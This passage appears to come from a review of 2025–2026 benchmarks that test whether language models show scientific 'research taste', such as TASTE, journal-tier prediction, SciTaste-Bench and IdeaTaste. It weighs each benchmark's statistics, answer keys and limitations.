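Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only confident judgements. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all judgements fell from 53% to 49%. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

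The recorded discussions give some idea of why experts disagree. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, and there may be no right way to weight them.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time, but to get this figure they often had to compare one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single researcher had scored both, they report 83% agreement.

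Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%. It seems unlikely that a leading model is worse than chance at recognising a good proposal. Such a low score could come from bad luck, since the margin of error on 92 pairs is about 10 points either way, or from a consistent preference for something these researchers dislike.

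There is evidence of such a mismatch. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four matches on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models were told not to focus on how closely a proposal answered its question, but they did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from failing to follow the marking instructions, and is weak evidence about how well the models judge research.

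The models had no chance to discuss anything, whereas both the answer key and the 77% come from researchers who had talked in pairs. Before they talked, the researchers' agreement was close to chance. So it is more accurate to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have compared notes. A model can do some of the same checking alone by reasoning for longer, and Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it did. But it was the only one of the five models tested this way that improved consistently, so a lack of time to reflect probably isn't the main reason the others did badly.

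To exceed humans on TASTE, a model would have to score reliably above 77%. With so few pairs, even a perfect judge who scored 87% would beat that figure by barely more than the margin of error. A model could also reach such a score by learning the preferences of ten particular people, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The answer key isn't based on the results of carrying out the proposals, so it can't show whether the preferred ones would have led to better research.

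### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models directly on experts' verdicts. Individual reviewers disagree a great deal, but Gong and colleagues argue that thousands of their decisions together reflect a consistent standard. They sorted journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A language model then condensed each published paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch is for a study of whether employers think less of applicants who list video gaming on a CV instead of volleyball.

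The models learned to predict the tier by training on 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field. This is imitation training, because the target is a decision people made. Gong and colleagues then tested the models on papers published after June 2025. For management research, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
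|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Typical junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Typical editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers' majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors' and board members' majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal placement | 59.2% |

The best trained model was small, with four billion parameters. It learned from the decisions of people like the editors and predicted such decisions far better than the editors did. This looks like Goldberg's result on a larger scale, with training averaging away the inconsistency of individual judges.

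However, the people were asked how good each idea was, then scored on where the paper appeared. An editor who thought a top journal had published a dull idea was marked wrong for saying so. The editors' and board members' results may also be noisy, because they spent only about two minutes on each pitch and their majority vote rests on about three ratings per pitch. But the junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch and their majority still reached only 41%, so noise can't explain the whole gap. Readers' opinions of an idea seem to differ systematically from what journals decide.

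The model's lead over other models also depends on having four tiers. When Gong and colleagues asked models which of two pitches was better, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on placements was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% before that training and 78.7% for the untrained GPT-5.2. The general models were fairly good at judging which pitch would do better but poor at judging where the tiers begin and end. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. The training may mostly have taught the model those boundaries. Similarly, the experts agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tiers, so they too might have come much closer to the trained model if they had compared pairs.

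The models may have learned which topics journals publish rather than how to recognise quality. In psychology, the best model placed 85.5% of pitches correctly without seeing any results. Where a paper is published depends heavily on how well the study was carried out, so such high accuracy suggests that the topic often reveals the journal. The lists for sociology include tourism journals, and those for public administration include accounting and environmental journals. If such journals are mostly in one tier, a model can place a pitch by its subject without assessing the idea.

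Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't be enough, because untrained models did little better than chance. This isn't convincing, because a model would still have to learn from examples which topics go with which tier. The models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% accuracy on the other seven fields, so much of what they had learned applied only to management.

However, the trained GPT-4.1 still placed 49.2% of management pitches correctly when each was cut to two or three sentences, compared with 55.0% for the full pitches. Another model, trained only on papers from 2015 to 2020, got 46.7% of the new ones right, still above the editors' majority vote. These results rule out reliance on wording or recent fashions alone, but the models could still be relying on a paper's topic, which neither change removes.

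This test showed that a model can predict journals' decisions better than editors do, but a model scores no higher on it for spotting a good idea that journals undervalue. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy for merit and warn that models trained on them may inherit a bias against novel work.

### Citations and other records

TastyBench, a small test from 2025, uses citations instead. It ranks 38 papers on training language models with reinforcement learning by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months, and compares this with a model's ranking of their core ideas. All the models tested did about equally badly. Gong and colleagues object to using citations because they also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. But a citation count doesn't depend on the opinions of the people a model is compared with, so a test like this could show that a model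 predicts influence better than researchers do. TastyBench can't show this because no researchers took it.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) combines seven measures into a single index and applies it to 300 papers in six fields. Citations make up 29.5% of the index and the journal's standing 15.3%. Another 10.1% depends on how many authors and countries were involved, so a paper with one author loses marks however good it is.

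Some models did much better when they had tools for looking up a paper's citations, journal and authors. The tools supply a large part of the answer, so this improvement isn't evidence of taste. With or without the tools, the models' scores barely correlated with the index on novelty, new combinations of concepts and disruptiveness (how far a paper breaks with earlier work). These measures are the closest to what people mean by a good idea, although their formulas are crude too. Gao and colleagues had no human comparison group, and a perfect score would only mean a model had reproduced their formula.

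### Asking the authors

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and puzzle from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, withheld the papers' hypotheses, and had the models propose their own. They then asked the scientists who wrote the papers, who should know most about the ideas, to rate the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them, and 6,749 replied.

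Bao and colleagues then had three models rate the same hypotheses. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of these qualities. The models mostly gave scores in the upper middle of the scale, even when the prompt encouraged extreme ones. The newest model is from 2025, so current models may do better.

Training on the scientists' ratings helped a lot. In biology, a trained model identified which of two hypotheses the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Bao and colleagues compare this with conference peer reviewers, who agree on which of two submissions is better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers judged whole papers by other people, while the scientists rated short hypotheses about their own work. A better standard would be how accurately a colleague could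 guess the same scientist's ratings.

The ratings are also biased towards hypotheses that resemble the scientist's own. Scientists rated these as more feasible and more likely to be true, and were readier to adopt them despite finding them less novel. They may often be right, since they know the subject well. But if a model proposed a true hypothesis that rivalled a scientist's false one, the test would probably count against the model. The test could therefore detect, in principle, whether the trained model predicts a scientist's opinion better than other scientists do, but not whether it is better at judging which hypotheses are true.

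Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, which state that something makes no difference, such as that expensive flour doesn't improve a baker's bread. The study found that all the models proposed them even less often, including two that could search the web. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. Bao and colleagues attribute it to the text that models learn from, which contains few studies that found no effect because researchers tend not to publish them.

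This is a shared error that models have inherited and made worse. If one scientist in twenty would propose that there is no effect, a model that always gives the most common kind of hypothesis will never propose it. Preferring the most likely answer helped chess networks by removing rare blunders, but here it removes a rare and useful kind of idea. Averaging several models wouldn't bring that idea back.

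Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share whose abstracts report a null result had been rising for years, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine, where AI use is higher. That fits their explanation, although the timing alone can't show that AI was the cause.

### Predicting what a field will do next

In November 2026, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then matched these against papers from 2026. For citations, the similarity of two documents is

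$$\frac{\text{works that both cite}}{\text{works that either cites}}$$

Two papers that each cite 30 works, 10 of them in common, get a citation score of 20%, because they share 10 of the 50 different works they cite between them. For ideas, a language model compared summaries of elements such as the problem, the motivation and the approach, and rarer matches counted for more. The "human level" is how well the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. They came much closer to people in the problems they chose than in their approaches.

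The comparison favours the human researchers, because in 2026 they could read one another's new work and respond to the same events, while the agents' library stopped in December 2025. Zhong and colleagues checked whether there were too few agents, but populations up to 17 times larger still fell well short of the human level. The six models were mostly small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

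The larger problem is that matching other people's research ideas is different from having good taste. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. In machine learning systems, with no topic assigned, Llama 4 Scout scored 4.3 for matching human ideas, compared with 0.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13.6 for the human papers. Yet the reviewers gave Llama's proposals the lowest average rating of any model's (22.5 out of 100) and DeepSeek's the highest (46.9, just below the papers' 49.5).

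Zhong and colleagues also used the reviewers to check whether proposals without a human counterpart might be good directions that people had overlooked. These proposals averaged 47 for expected success, against 54 for proposals with a counterpart and 71 for the published papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals without a counterpart were weaker. This is probably true on average for these models, though the two groups of proposals had nearly the same overall rating (38 and 39). The reviewers belong to the same research community and may share its blind spots. They also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, so they weren't judging them entirely blind.

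A model would exceed the human level on IdeaTaste if its proposals resembled the 2026 papers more than those papers resembled one another, which would make it more conventional than the researchers. A model that found a better direction than anyone in the field had would score close to zero on ideas.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, deliberately looked for such directions. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas and considered every possible combination of three. One network learned which ideas fit together in a single paper. Another learned which combinations existing authors were in a position to think of, given their past work. Each combination $S$ then received the score

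$$(1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S)$$

where $z_C$ is how well the ideas fit together, $z_U$ is how unlikely existing authors are to combine them, and $\beta$ is the weight on unlikeliness, which was 0.7 in the main comparison. Human raters scored the resulting ideas about as highly, on average, as the best ideas-by-prompt method using Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An idea can therefore be unlikely to occur to researchers without seeming worse to them.

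Artiles and colleagues also tested the method against later papers. Using only data from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, and this selection included combinations from 2025 papers 36 times as often as chance would predict. For strictly new combinations, giving weight to unlikeliness raised the rate to about three times chance. This is closer to scoring by outcomes than experts' ratings are, but the only outcome measured is publication. A good idea so unusual that nobody writes a paper about it would count as a miss.
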